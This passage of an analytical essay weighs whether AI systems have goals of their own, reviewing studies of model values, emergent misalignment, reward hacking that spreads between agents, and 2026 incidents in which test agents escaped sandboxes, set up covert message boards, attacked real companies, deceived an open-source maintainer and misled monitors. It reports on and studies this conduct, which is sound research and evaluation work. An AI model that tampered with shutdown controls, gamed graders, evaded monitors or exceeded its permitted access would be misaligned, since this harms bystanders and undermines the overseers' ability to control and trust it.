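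These objections seem right about the three-quarters figure, which nobody should treat as a forecast. They don't affect Omohundro's simpler starting observation that a system can't finish its task while it is off, however it got the task. But something can be useful to a system without the system pursuing it. Thorstad would find money useful and still would not rob a bank, because of other things Thorstad values. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes this point about shutdown, arguing that staying on may serve one of an agent's goals without serving all of them together. An assistant that is disposed both to finish a report and to obey the people in charge has a reason to stop when they tell it to. So a great deal depends on whether training reliably gives a system the disposition to obey.

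Thorstad is more optimistic about this than the evidence allows. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused and gave sensible reasons. This shows that the model understood what people want, which Russell had assumed in his example that a machine might not. But many of the agents in Vaid's experiment broke the rule even though they had been given it.

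Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, tested how often current models behave as the thesis predicts. They gave ten models seven routine computing jobs, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one job, an agent had to finish some analyses before its virtual machine shut down, and it could either ask for more time or tamper with the shutdown controls. Across all jobs and conditions, the models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of those runs.

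The rate rose most, by 15.7 percentage points, when the researchers made the job impossible to complete honestly. Telling the models that success was critical had no comparable effect. This fits the incentives in the programming tests, where a shortcut helps most when honest work can't succeed. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues caution that they recorded what the models did, and that a shortcut need not come from a plan against anyone's interests. The results don't show a machine seeking control over humanity, a claim that Thorstad rightly says would need much stronger evidence. They do suggest that models sometimes take shortcuts they shouldn't when doing so is useful, and that how often they do so varies a great deal from one model to another.

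Turner now worries more about people than about machines that turn against them unprompted. Turner's concerns include people building models into agents and setting them to work on huge projects, competition pushing companies to automate their decisions, and governments misusing AI. This is close to the tool view. But Turner expressly excludes systems that developers deliberately train to act on their own, and such training has since become common. The argument is therefore less reassuring about today's agents than about the chatbots it mainly covered.

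### If the mistake was a human one

A defender of the tool view can accept most of this and still argue that every example begins with a human mistake. Somebody rewarded the gardener for what it could see, put all the coins on the right, or left a loophole in the tests. On this view, a machine that follows a badly chosen reward is still doing what people made it do. This is Samuel's reply to Wiener, adapted to systems that learn. It is often right about blame, since a company that trains a model on tests it knows to be faulty should answer for the result.

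A defender who replies this way gives up the design premise, however, because someone who makes a mistake gets a result they did not choose. Anyone who calls the reward a mistake admits that a system with no values of its own can work towards something nobody wanted, which is the other side's point. The defender can still claim that people are responsible, but can no longer argue that a machine is safe in the hands of decent people because it has no goals except theirs.

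The word "error" also covers very different cases. The gardener's designers could easily have foreseen that a bucket would hide the tomatoes. In CoinRun the reward was correct, but the training levels contained a coincidence that did no harm until someone moved the coin. Nobody can list all the coincidences of this kind in a large language model's training text. More care will prevent the first kind of error, but for the second, developers have to find out what the model learned by testing it in situations unlike its training.

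The person who made the mistake is usually not the person who uses the system. Even if an official in the benefits office has read the manual, followed the rules and wished every claimant well, the agent will keep asking for hospital letters.

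## Do today's models have goals or values?

The benefits agent that keeps asking for hospital letters acts as though it wants them, but it may only be repeating a habit. Researchers have tested in several ways whether language models have anything better described as a goal or a value, and their results don't agree well.

### Three tests

Here, a "value" means a disposition, since that is the sense that matters for harm, and there are three tests for it. First, the model's choices should be consistent. Someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water should also prefer tea to water. Second, the preference should persist when the question is reworded or asked in a different setting. Third, it should affect what the model does. A man who tells every pollster that he cares about rivers but throws his old batteries into one passes the first two tests and fails the third.

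People sometimes fail each of the three tests, so passing is a matter of degree. Passing would not show that a model feels anything, and a model could still be dangerous if it failed.

### Five hundred outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for values in language models. They collected 500 short descriptions of possible events, some trivial, such as receiving a kayak, and others momentous, such as a 10% fall in global poverty. They showed a model two descriptions at a time and asked which event it would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B".

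Mazeika and colleagues asked each question with the two options in both orders, because models sometimes favour a letter regardless of which option it labels. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to answer A, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer B. Averaging over the two orders turns this bias into an even split, which the researchers count as indifference.

They then looked for a set of scores that would explain the choices. Each outcome *x* has an average score μ(*x*), called its utility, and a variance σ²(*x*), which allows for some wavering. The probability that the model picks *x* over *y* is

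P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) ),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. Suppose a kayak has an average score of 1 and a ten-dollar note has an average score of 0, each with a variance of one half. The formula gives Φ(1), so the model should pick the kayak about 84% of the time. No set of scores can predict the choices of a model that answers at random, so the accuracy of the predictions measures how consistent a model is.

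A simpler measure counts cycles. A model has a cycle if it picks the kayak over a horse, the horse over a parrot and the parrot over the kayak. Choosing by coin toss would produce cycles in a quarter of all trios, because two of the eight possible patterns of three choices are cycles. The largest models produced cycles in less than 1% of trios.

Consistency rose with capability across the 23 models in the study. Models that did better on a broad multiple-choice exam had fewer cycles, and the scores predicted their choices more accurately. This result is strong, and it is more convincing because the weak models did poorly, which shows that a model can fail the test.

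The preferences were also fairly stable. Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased them, relabelled the options and buried them in long programming logs. GPT-4o's scores stayed closely correlated across these versions, though every version made the model choose one of two options.

The evidence about how models act is weaker. The researchers asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire in a particular museum, and compared its answers with its scores. The largest models named their highest-scoring option more than 60% of the time. This suggests the scores help predict answers to questions beyond the original ones, although saying which painting to save is very different from acting to save it.

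Some of the preferences were disturbing. The researchers calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were less willing to have their values changed, though they tended to be more averse to gaining power by coercion.

Larger models from different companies also had more similar preferences, which Mazeika and colleagues attribute to overlapping training text. Companies that want similar assistants might also produce similar preferences on purpose. But it is hard to imagine a company choosing that exchange rate between American and Japanese lives, so if GPT-4o has it, the design premise is false.

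The study's last experiment gives the tool view some support, because it shows that people can change a model's preferences. The researchers retrained a small Llama model to match the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the assembly rose from 73.2% to 90.6%.

### Adding "no preference"

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, doubted the finding about human lives. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same 11 countries, using a four-point scale that forced it to favour one side, and it again favoured some countries over others. When they added a midpoint labelled "No preference", GPT-4o chose it for every pair.

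This is a serious problem for the claim that GPT-4o values an American life at a tenth of a Japanese one, but it doesn't show that the model has no leaning at all. A man who says he doesn't mind where he sits, but always sits by the window, has a slight preference, and forcing him to choose is a reasonable way to find it. Still, a slight preference is very different from a willingness to let nine Americans die to save one Japanese person. The model might also have learned in training to answer "no preference" because it sounds decent. To settle this, researchers would need to give the model something to allocate, such as ambulances, without asking it about nationality.

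Khan and colleagues also ran broader tests on five models. They took 180 questions from international opinion surveys and reversed the order of the answers, or asked for a number instead of words. These changes often moved a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries. In another test, models compared job applicants' cover letters that differed in cultural tone, such as how individualist or collectivist they sounded. The models' preferences shifted when they had to give reasons first. On some cultural dimensions, their preferences also shifted when the prompt called the model a career coach instead of a hiring manager.

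The models fail the test of persistence on these subjects, but a person with no settled opinion about the tone of cover letters would waver too. A model could have stable preferences about poverty and none about cover letters, and Khan and colleagues accept that models may be stable in particular circumstances. Their results are a good reason to distrust any claim about a model's values that rests on asking in only one way.

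### From answers to actions

Studies from 2026 have found the same consistency in newer models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) applied the same method to seven models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, using outcomes about religions, animals, countries and policies. The scores correctly predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices that the researchers had held back, and at least 88.9% for every combination of model and subject. The study then used these rankings in experiments on behaviour. It reports that a model does not necessarily work harder when an outcome it ranks highly is at stake, as a person who badly wanted that outcome usually would.

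*Value Leakage* (2026), by contrast, found that the stakes did affect models' behavior. When a task led to a donation, the number of attempts models made depended on who would receive the money. The researchers stopped each run after 300 turns to limit the cost, which cut short 106 of the 850 runs by Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most of these were in the conditions where it was already most persistent, so the published averages understate how long it would have continued. This is the kind of evidence that the test of action requires, and a charity could reasonably object to an assistant that gave up sooner on its donations than on another recipient's.

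The two findings may conflict less than they appear to, because the results depend heavily on how researchers identify a preference. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) had models choose between actions with uncertain outcomes and inferred their preferences from the choices. These inferred preferences described the models' later actions much better than the preferences the models stated when asked. Mazeika and colleagues relied mainly on stated preferences.

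*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) objects to calling a preference "revealed" when the model has only answered a hypothetical question. It instead offers models a choice between real tasks. It also cites recent work in which different models professed almost identical values, agreeing far more than people do, but often acted against those values. An official who wants to know what the benefits agent values would therefore learn little by asking it, and should look at which claims it approves.

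### Narrow training, broad change

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering ordinary programming requests with insecure code. The retrained model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) explains that a model changed in this way can still refuse a plainly harmful request while giving alarming answers about power or society. This differs from a jailbreak, in which a user tricks a model into dropping its safeguards.

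OpenAI's researchers tested the effect with better controls in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They trained copies of GPT-4o on bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and trained other copies on good advice in the same subjects. They then asked each copy 44 unrelated questions. Only the bad advice made the model malicious, so retraining alone was not the cause. When a user asked the copy trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

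Mild misalignment appeared when only a quarter of the health advice in the training set was subtly wrong, though with code it took about three quarters. The effect has appeared in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models as well as OpenAI's. The OpenAI researchers also cite experiments on much smaller models, one of which gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while remaining coherent 99% of the time. But Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the change as broad but uneven across questions.

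In another control, the user in the training examples explicitly asks for insecure code, which changes what the bad answers imply. The model then learns to write insecure code without becoming malicious elsewhere, according to *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026). Anthropic's remedy of telling a model that cheating was acceptable worked in much the same way.

The misaligned tendency carries over between subjects as different as car maintenance and bank robbery, but it is much less persistent over time. When the OpenAI researchers took a model that had learned from insecure code and trained it on about 120 examples of secure code, its rate of misaligned answers fell to 0.1%. The same amount of correct health advice, which has nothing to do with code, lowered the rate to 0.5%. A person's character is usually more stable than this. The researchers add that other kinds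 of misalignment may be harder to remove.

These questions mostly tested what the model said. The best evidence that such a change affects what a model does comes from Anthropic's experiment, in which a model that had learned to cheat also tried to sabotage a tool for detecting cheating.

### Evidence from inside the models

OpenAI's researchers also looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks a network's activity into many separate patterns, in the hope that each will correspond to something people can recognise. They compared the strength of about 2.1 million patterns before and after the bad training, then strengthened the most promising ones, one at a time, to see what each would do.

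Ten patterns had especially strong effects on misalignment. The strongest, which the researchers call the "toxic persona", usually responds to text in which morally dubious characters are speaking. Strengthening it made an ordinary GPT-4o malicious, and weakening it made the badly trained copies behave better. Because the researchers changed the pattern directly, this is better evidence than a correlation. The pattern also grew noticeably stronger when only 5% of the training examples were bad, even though the model still gave no misaligned answers in the tests. Monitoring it might therefore give developers an early warning.

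Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar patterns in four models whose weights are public. Strengthening single patterns raised the rate of misaligned answers to as much as 62% in previously well-behaved models, and reversing the procedure returned misaligned models almost to normal. When they searched a million web documents for text associated with these patterns, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. It is very unlikely that developers chose what their models would learn from these stories.

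Zhang and colleagues add that a model's internal activity before the narrow training helps predict which questions it will answer badly afterwards. So the bad examples may partly bring out something already in the model. In *Persona vectors*, Anthropic researchers describe other patterns of internal activity that control a model's character traits. They admit that the source of these traits is poorly understood and that shaping them is "more of an art than a science".

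Mazeika and colleagues also trained a simple program to read an outcome's utility from a model's internal activity, and it worked better on larger models. This shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it to make decisions. Experiments that strengthen or weaken a pattern in that activity are better evidence of whether it does.

Several of OpenAI's ten patterns related to sarcasm, so some of the malicious advice may have been closer to a tasteless joke than to a plan, but it would be just as harmful to anyone who followed it.

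### What an agent does after seeing a cheat

Betley's and OpenAI's experiments altered the model itself. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid changed only what the model could read. Few agents cheated to pass a faulty test when they worked alone. In teams, 94% of agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in the shared record cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work there.

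Vaid then varied the number of accepted cheats in the record, using 78 agents for each figure below.

| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. In all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test instead.

The agents seem to have copied the cheat partly because they took its acceptance as permission. When the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. Vaid also looked inside a small Llama model for activity associated with being told that cheating is allowed. On a scale where working alone scores 0 and explicit permission scores 1, seeing an accepted cheat scored 0.49, and seeing the same cheat without a label scored 0.35.

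But permission can't be the whole explanation, because many agents copied cheats that were listed as rejected in the record. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated anyway. A teammate's cheat also showed an agent how to pass the faulty test.

### No values, or unstable ones?

These agents seem to have been somewhat disposed to follow the rule, rather than only waiting for an excuse to break it. Nearly all of them kept to it when they worked alone. When the record carried no labels, a warning from an honest teammate that named the faulty test and the rule cut cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18. The warning would have had little effect on agents with no disposition to follow the rule. Once the record had marked the cheat as accepted, however, 82% still cheated after a warning.

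The agents also didn't acquire a lasting tendency to cheat. Vaid gave some of them a second problem with an empty record. Among agents that continued in the same conversation, 70% cheated again if they had seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread from neighbour to neighbour on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second.

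These agents are probably best described as having a weak disposition to follow the rule and a stronger one to do what their surroundings treat as normal. That would mean they have values, but unstable ones. People can be like this too. Giving the highest shock in Milgram's experiment did not mean that a participant had no objection to hurting a stranger.

Opus 5.5 does better on persistence, at least in this setting. But Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, copied its teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Results from one kind of task are not enough to conclude that a whole family of models is honest.

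Neither conclusion gives much support to the tool view. If the agents had no values, they should have followed people's instructions not to cheat. If their values are unstable, the benefits office has a practical problem, because an agent that passes every test when tested alone may behave quite differently once it can read other agents' decisions.

### Apes and anecdotes

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lessons from a Chimp* that many claims about what AI systems want go well beyond the evidence. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Their paper criticizes research on "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, and compares that research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

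A chimpanzee called Washoe had learned more than a hundred signs. When she saw a swan, she signed "water bird", and many people thought she had composed a phrase. The psychologist Herbert Terrace hoped that his own chimpanzee, Nim, would interpret for other apes. But when Terrace recorded Nim's sessions and counted the signs, he found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. In Nim's most famous sentence, which was 16 signs long, he repeatedly asked for an orange.

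Summerfield and colleagues argue that research on scheming likewise relies on anecdotes, often lacks control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describes its results in loaded mental terms. In one of their examples, researchers tell a model to finish as many problems as it can and also to switch itself off, and when it wavers, they report that it resists shutdown. A model might waver in the same way if someone told it to recommend one dessert and mentioned that another was better, but nobody would treat that as evidence of a threat to humanity.

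Some of this criticism applies to *Utility Engineering*, which calls GPT-4o selfish because of its answers to forced choices. It applies much less to research on emergent misalignment. Summerfield and colleagues single out Betley's paper for carefully testing how far the effect generalises. Vaid avoids most of the faults they describe by registering each experiment in advance and usually changing one thing at a time. Vaid's experiments were narrow, though, because every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat.

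They also argue that a model that misbehaves only when told to is much less worrying than one that does so unprompted, because people can tell it to behave. That is a fair reply to experiments in which researchers practically ask for the bad behaviour. But Vaid's agents broke a rule written into their instructions, and nobody had asked the retrained GPT-4o to recommend a crime.

### Playing a part

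Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor. Someone who plays a gangster convincingly on stage has not shown any wish to hurt anyone, and will probably behave differently at home. The comparison draws on Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023). *Role-Play with Large Language Models* argues that a model learns from novels, interviews and film scripts, and continues a conversation as a suitable character would. On this view, a chatbot pleads for its life because characters in its position often do.

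Shanahan and colleagues compare a model's character to the object in a game of twenty questions. A person who plays fairly thinks of an object and sticks to it. A model may answer without having chosen an object, only making each answer fit its earlier ones. If the person guessing gives up, asks for the object and then has the model generate that reply again, it may name a different object that fits just as well. They think several characters may likewise fit the conversation so far, and that each further reply narrows them down.

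*Utility Engineering* contains some unintended support for this account. Its researchers had a Llama model answer their questions while playing various American politicians. The model's scores as Bernie Sanders had a correlation of 0.98 with its scores as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but only 0.13 with its scores as Donald Trump. The same model can therefore produce very different preferences. When researchers find that a model has consistent values, they may have found the values of the character it is playing.

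Shanahan and colleagues were writing mainly about models that had been through only the first stage of training, and said it was unclear how well their account would fit models with further training. Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, have extended it to those models. On their account, the later training selects and refines one character, the Assistant. Each training example makes the Assistant more like the sort of person who would give the answer in that example, so training on insecure code that nobody asked for makes it more malicious in general.

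The account also explains some otherwise baffling behaviour. A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. In another test, researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, using a phrase about hiding its secret goal. The model continued that the goal was making paperclips, as in the well-known story. Anthropic's later training is very unlikely to have rewarded an interest in paperclips.

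Marks and colleagues leave open whether the Assistant character explains everything a model does. The underlying model might have no aims of its own and just run the Assistant, or it might have its own aims and play the Assistant only when that serves them. The experiments described here don't rule out either possibility, though the first, simpler possibility accounts for most of the results.

Even if a model is only role-playing, it can do real harm. Shanahan and colleagues point out that someone who has sent money to a real bank account will not be consoled to learn that the agent was only playing a fraudster. An actor playing a gangster carries a fake gun and goes home after the show, but an AI agent may have a working email account and play the same part all day for thousands of people. If something in a claimant's file leads the benefits agent to act like an official who thinks everyone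 is a cheat, the claimant loses the money whether or not the agent sincerely believes this.

The role-play account affects how people should test for bad behavior. A model with one fixed aim would tend to pursue it wherever it could, so testers might catch it in many different situations. But a model that plays roles may behave impeccably until a cue prompts it to play a bad one, and that cue may be as ordinary as the word "accepted" beside a colleague's work.

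## What the incidents of 2026 show

In July 2026, an AI agent taking one of OpenAI's security tests planned to run code on the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts other people's models and data. The agent noted that its task did not cover attacks on outside companies, and it paused. It resumed when another agent wrote "GO" on a message board they shared and set a six-minute deadline.

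Between July and September, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that AI systems had attacked real companies or people during tests. Investigators have detailed logs of these attacks, and in some cases they could rerun a key moment with one thing changed. Nobody outside the Pentagon has such logs for the strike on Minab. Investigators can therefore examine how much the attacks during tests depended on the access people had left open and how much on the models' dispositions.

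### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the breach to May, when the company was training several research models it did not plan to release. Many of the agents worked in sandboxes without internet access or any approved way to contact one another. But the sandboxes shared a service that supplied software, and agents began leaving each other notes there. By late May they had also found a way to reach the internet through it.

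OpenAI had several chances to stop this. One of its teams saw some of the notes and the forbidden internet use in late May, but the people who later handled the security response did not know how much the agents were communicating. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert that staff traced to the agents. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the staff on call decided the test could continue. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the shared service. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI's repair also wiped the message board, and the company believed it had fixed the problem. By 8 July the agents had built a new board using a different method.

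The test was ExploitGym, in which an agent has to exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks. Those tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents that were stuck searched other companies' systems for answers.

OpenAI's agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. Agents running another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, copied some private test data into a public dataset. The agents also got into an application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its agents were responsible.

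Most of the agents had already obtained the correct flag by cheating. But after reading the published description of ExploitGym, they concluded that the grader would also check whether they had used the intended flaw. OpenAI's version did not check this, so their attack on a company, which was an attempt at specification gaming, could not have raised their scores.

### Anthropic's four incidents

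Nine days after OpenAI admitted its part, Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In September Anthropic added a fourth, which dated from January. Each involved a "capture-the-flag" exercise, built by the same outside partner, in which the model had to break into a fictional organisation's system and find a flag. According to the instructions, there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

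In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious program in the main public repository for Python software. The repository removed it within an hour, but fifteen outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes all fifteen belonged to security firms that install new software in isolation to check it. One of the systems leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter a firm's live database.

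Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target and attacked it in four runs. In the worst run, it downloaded users' email addresses and deleted an account. An internal research model lost its target when the target machine shut down on schedule. It searched for the machine and broke into a stranger's system, but stopped when it recognised a real company's name. An early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target and tried to abandon the task, but the command to do so did not work. It tried to abandon the task seven more times during the run, but meanwhile it also broke into an outside system and read one person's private information.

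Two of the organisations in the first three incidents had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

### The UK test

In July, AISI ran a security challenge 122 times with seven models. It gave the models internet access because a human attacker would have it, and switched off the filters that block cyberattacks in the public versions. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in ten of the runs.

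In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project. It invented several people to pressure one of the project's maintainers to accept the code. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no real-world harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) called its model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

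### The case against the people in charge

People who hold the tool view do not see rebellion in any of this. SE Gyges (2026), in *AI Isn't That Dangerous*, points out that the systems "were told to hack into things" and says that they hit the wrong ones, "which is a reasonable mistake". Gyges' remedy is to make people watch their AI, as already happens with airlines and pharmacists. Hiltzik (2026), in *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own*, argues that the systems were still under their handlers' control, but that the handlers had encouraged the behaviour and "taken their eyes off the ball".

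The organisations' own reports support much of this. OpenAI has monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it was not running them on this test. It estimates that they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It also found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and software can cut a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure on this test more than a hundredfold. AISI admits that it kept giving models open internet access without reconsidering the risk quickly enough as they improved. In some of its runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without going out of bounds.

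People had also failed to give some of the models a way to stop. When Anthropic reran the research model's incident with a working command for ending an impossible task, the model used it every time, within four turns of losing its target. Once people noticed what was happening, they could switch the systems off. AISI ended all its runs within an hour of the alert.

Some details fit this reading less well. Hiltzik writes that OpenAI disabled its safeguards to see what would happen. OpenAI says it wanted to measure what the models could do, and it had tried to keep them off the internet. It is also hard to see how the handlers controlled the agents without knowing what the agents were doing. Gyges' idea of a reasonable mistake fits Opus 4.7, which confused two companies with similar names, but not the attack on the software project. Mythos 5 had not confused the maintainer with its target.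 It was deceiving a bystander to reach the target, and nobody had told it to deceive anyone.

### Discounting the evidence

In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models kept writing in their reasoning that the internet was a simulation. By September it thought it had put too much trust in what the models wrote. It now also blamed the models for biased reasoning, meaning that they interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and for recklessness in pursuing the task.

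To test for bias, the researchers took the responses that Mythos 5 had received from outside systems and showed them one at a time to fresh copies of the model. The copies judged that 79% came from real systems. During the incident itself, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in about 1% of its steps. The gap suggests bias, but Anthropic had told the model that it had no internet access, which gave it some reason to suspect a simulation.

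Another experiment avoids this difficulty. The researchers went back to the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit itself to publishing the malicious program, and added signs that the outside world was real. The model then noted that the target might be real in about 88% of reruns, up from 11%, but it went ahead in about 45% either way. The evidence changed what the model wrote without noticeably changing what it did, so its behavior is hard to explain as an honest mistake about the facts.

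Telling the model bluntly that the connection led to the live internet stopped it from uploading the program by its original route, but in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Reminders about the limits of the task quickly became less effective. The model stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns.

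Opus 4.7, by contrast, usually acknowledged that the company was real but assumed it had permission to attack. Extra evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, but a notice forbidding access cut the share of reruns in which the model touched the company's system from 69% to 23%, and a note from the operator cut it to zero. Clear instructions would probably have been enough to stop this model.

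They may not be enough for Mythos 5. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the UK incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. AISI (2026) found that telling the model its target was a real person with no connection to the test did not lower the rate of attack. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's finding that a blunt statement worked. The two set-ups differed in many ways, so it would be unwise to treat either result as a general rule about what stops this model. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar behaviour in other developers' models, though it was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

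None of these incidents shows that a model had a secret plan. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in its four incidents, and no attempt to conceal anything. Arthur Samuel might have called the attacks "subsidiary intentions", since they all served a task that people had set. But nobody had chosen the attacks, and the model continued them despite evidence that should have led it to stop.

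People did make one decision that probably contributed. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, the first with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting failure when a task was impossible. Employees found the second version, trained without these exercises, much more usable, and it scored only slightly worse on the alignment tests, so Anthropic released that one. It now calls leaving the exercises out a mistake. Those who see AI as only a tool can count this as human error, but the people who made the decision were choosing a more convenient assistant, and their tests had not shown that it would behave so recklessly.

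### The same model without the access

One way to separate the two causes is to ask what would have happened if the same model had been unable to reach outsiders. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that access was open by mistake in the company's own first incidents and by choice in the UK test. In both cases, closing it would have prevented the harm, whatever was wrong with the models. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended, and Mythos 5 could not have pressured a maintainer it had no way to contact.

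OpenAI had withheld access from the agents, but they obtained it for themselves. To prevent the breach by controlling access, OpenAI would have needed a sandbox without the flaws the agents found, some of which nobody had known about. Yann LeCun's explanation that the sandboxes leaked is correct but incomplete, because agents with no inclination to look for leaks would probably have stayed inside the same sandbox. The agents gained access partly because they were disposed to look for it.

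Closer supervision, which Gyges recommends, would often have helped too. But the same disposition can mislead the supervisor. Anthropic reviewed the incidents with an AI monitor that checks a model's work afterwards. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When the researchers hid the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. Anthropic says its newer monitors, which can block an action as it happens, catch this behaviour reliably.

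Cutting off access is also much easier in a test than in real use. The benefits office can keep its agent off the internet, but the agent needs access to the claims to decide them.

### Different models with the same access

The other way is to keep the access the same and change the model. The UK test did this by accident, since all seven models could use the internet. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 9 of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35, while the other five models took none in a combined 44 runs. These differences suggest that open access was not the whole explanation. But the comparison was not controlled. AISI used two versions of the challenge, some prompts were faulty, and some agents found and reused accounts left by earlier agents, so the nine runs were not independent.

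Anthropic later compared models more directly. In September it published results from simulations based on the incidents, and in November it tested newer models in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026) reports the November tests.

| Test | What counted | Mythos 5 | Later models |
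|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated capture-the-flag task | A severely harmful action | 82% | Opus 5: 31%; Mythos 5.1: 33% |
| Coding tasks blocked by a simulated sandbox | An attempt to get out | 59% | Opus 5: 15%; Mythos 5.1: 0% |
| Deliberately weakened sandbox | Using credentials or files from outside it | 39% | Opus 5.5: 3.3%; Mythos 5.2: 3.1% |

The three tests measured different things, so only comparisons within a row mean much. The September rates are also probably too high, because an automated tester was trying to draw out bad behaviour. Still, the later models did better every time, although they had the same opportunities. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as the most capable model in the September comparison, so the later models were not simply weaker and able to do less damage. Mythos 5 was not always the worst, as the older Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave the simulated sandbox in 70% of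 runs.

The clearest comparison comes from a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face. None of the eight Claude models that Anthropic had released attacked the simulated company. But a variant of one of them, Opus 4.8, which the researchers had trained in settings that rewarded cheating, attacked in 38% of runs. Both versions of Opus 4.8 had the same access and a common origin, so the extra training almost certainly caused the difference. The experiment was small and the researchers had corrupted the variant on purpose, but it shows that the same access can be harmless or dangerous depending on what a model has learned.

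### Why neither cause has its own share

If the harm needed both careless access and bad dispositions, there is no single answer to what percentage came from each. Similarly, a gas explosion needs a leak and a spark, and nobody can say how much of the explosion the spark caused.

The credit due to better access control and to a better model depends on which fix comes first, as the November figures illustrate if we treat them as though they described real work. With an opening to the outside, Mythos 5 would misuse it on 39 occasions out of 100, and a later model on about 3. With no opening, neither model could misuse anything. If the company closes the opening first, that prevents all 39 cases, and replacing the model then prevents no more. If it replaces the model first, that prevents about 36, and closing the opening prevents the remaining 3. Averaging the two orders credits access control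 with 21 cases and the better model with 18, which add up to 39, but the facts don't require us to average.

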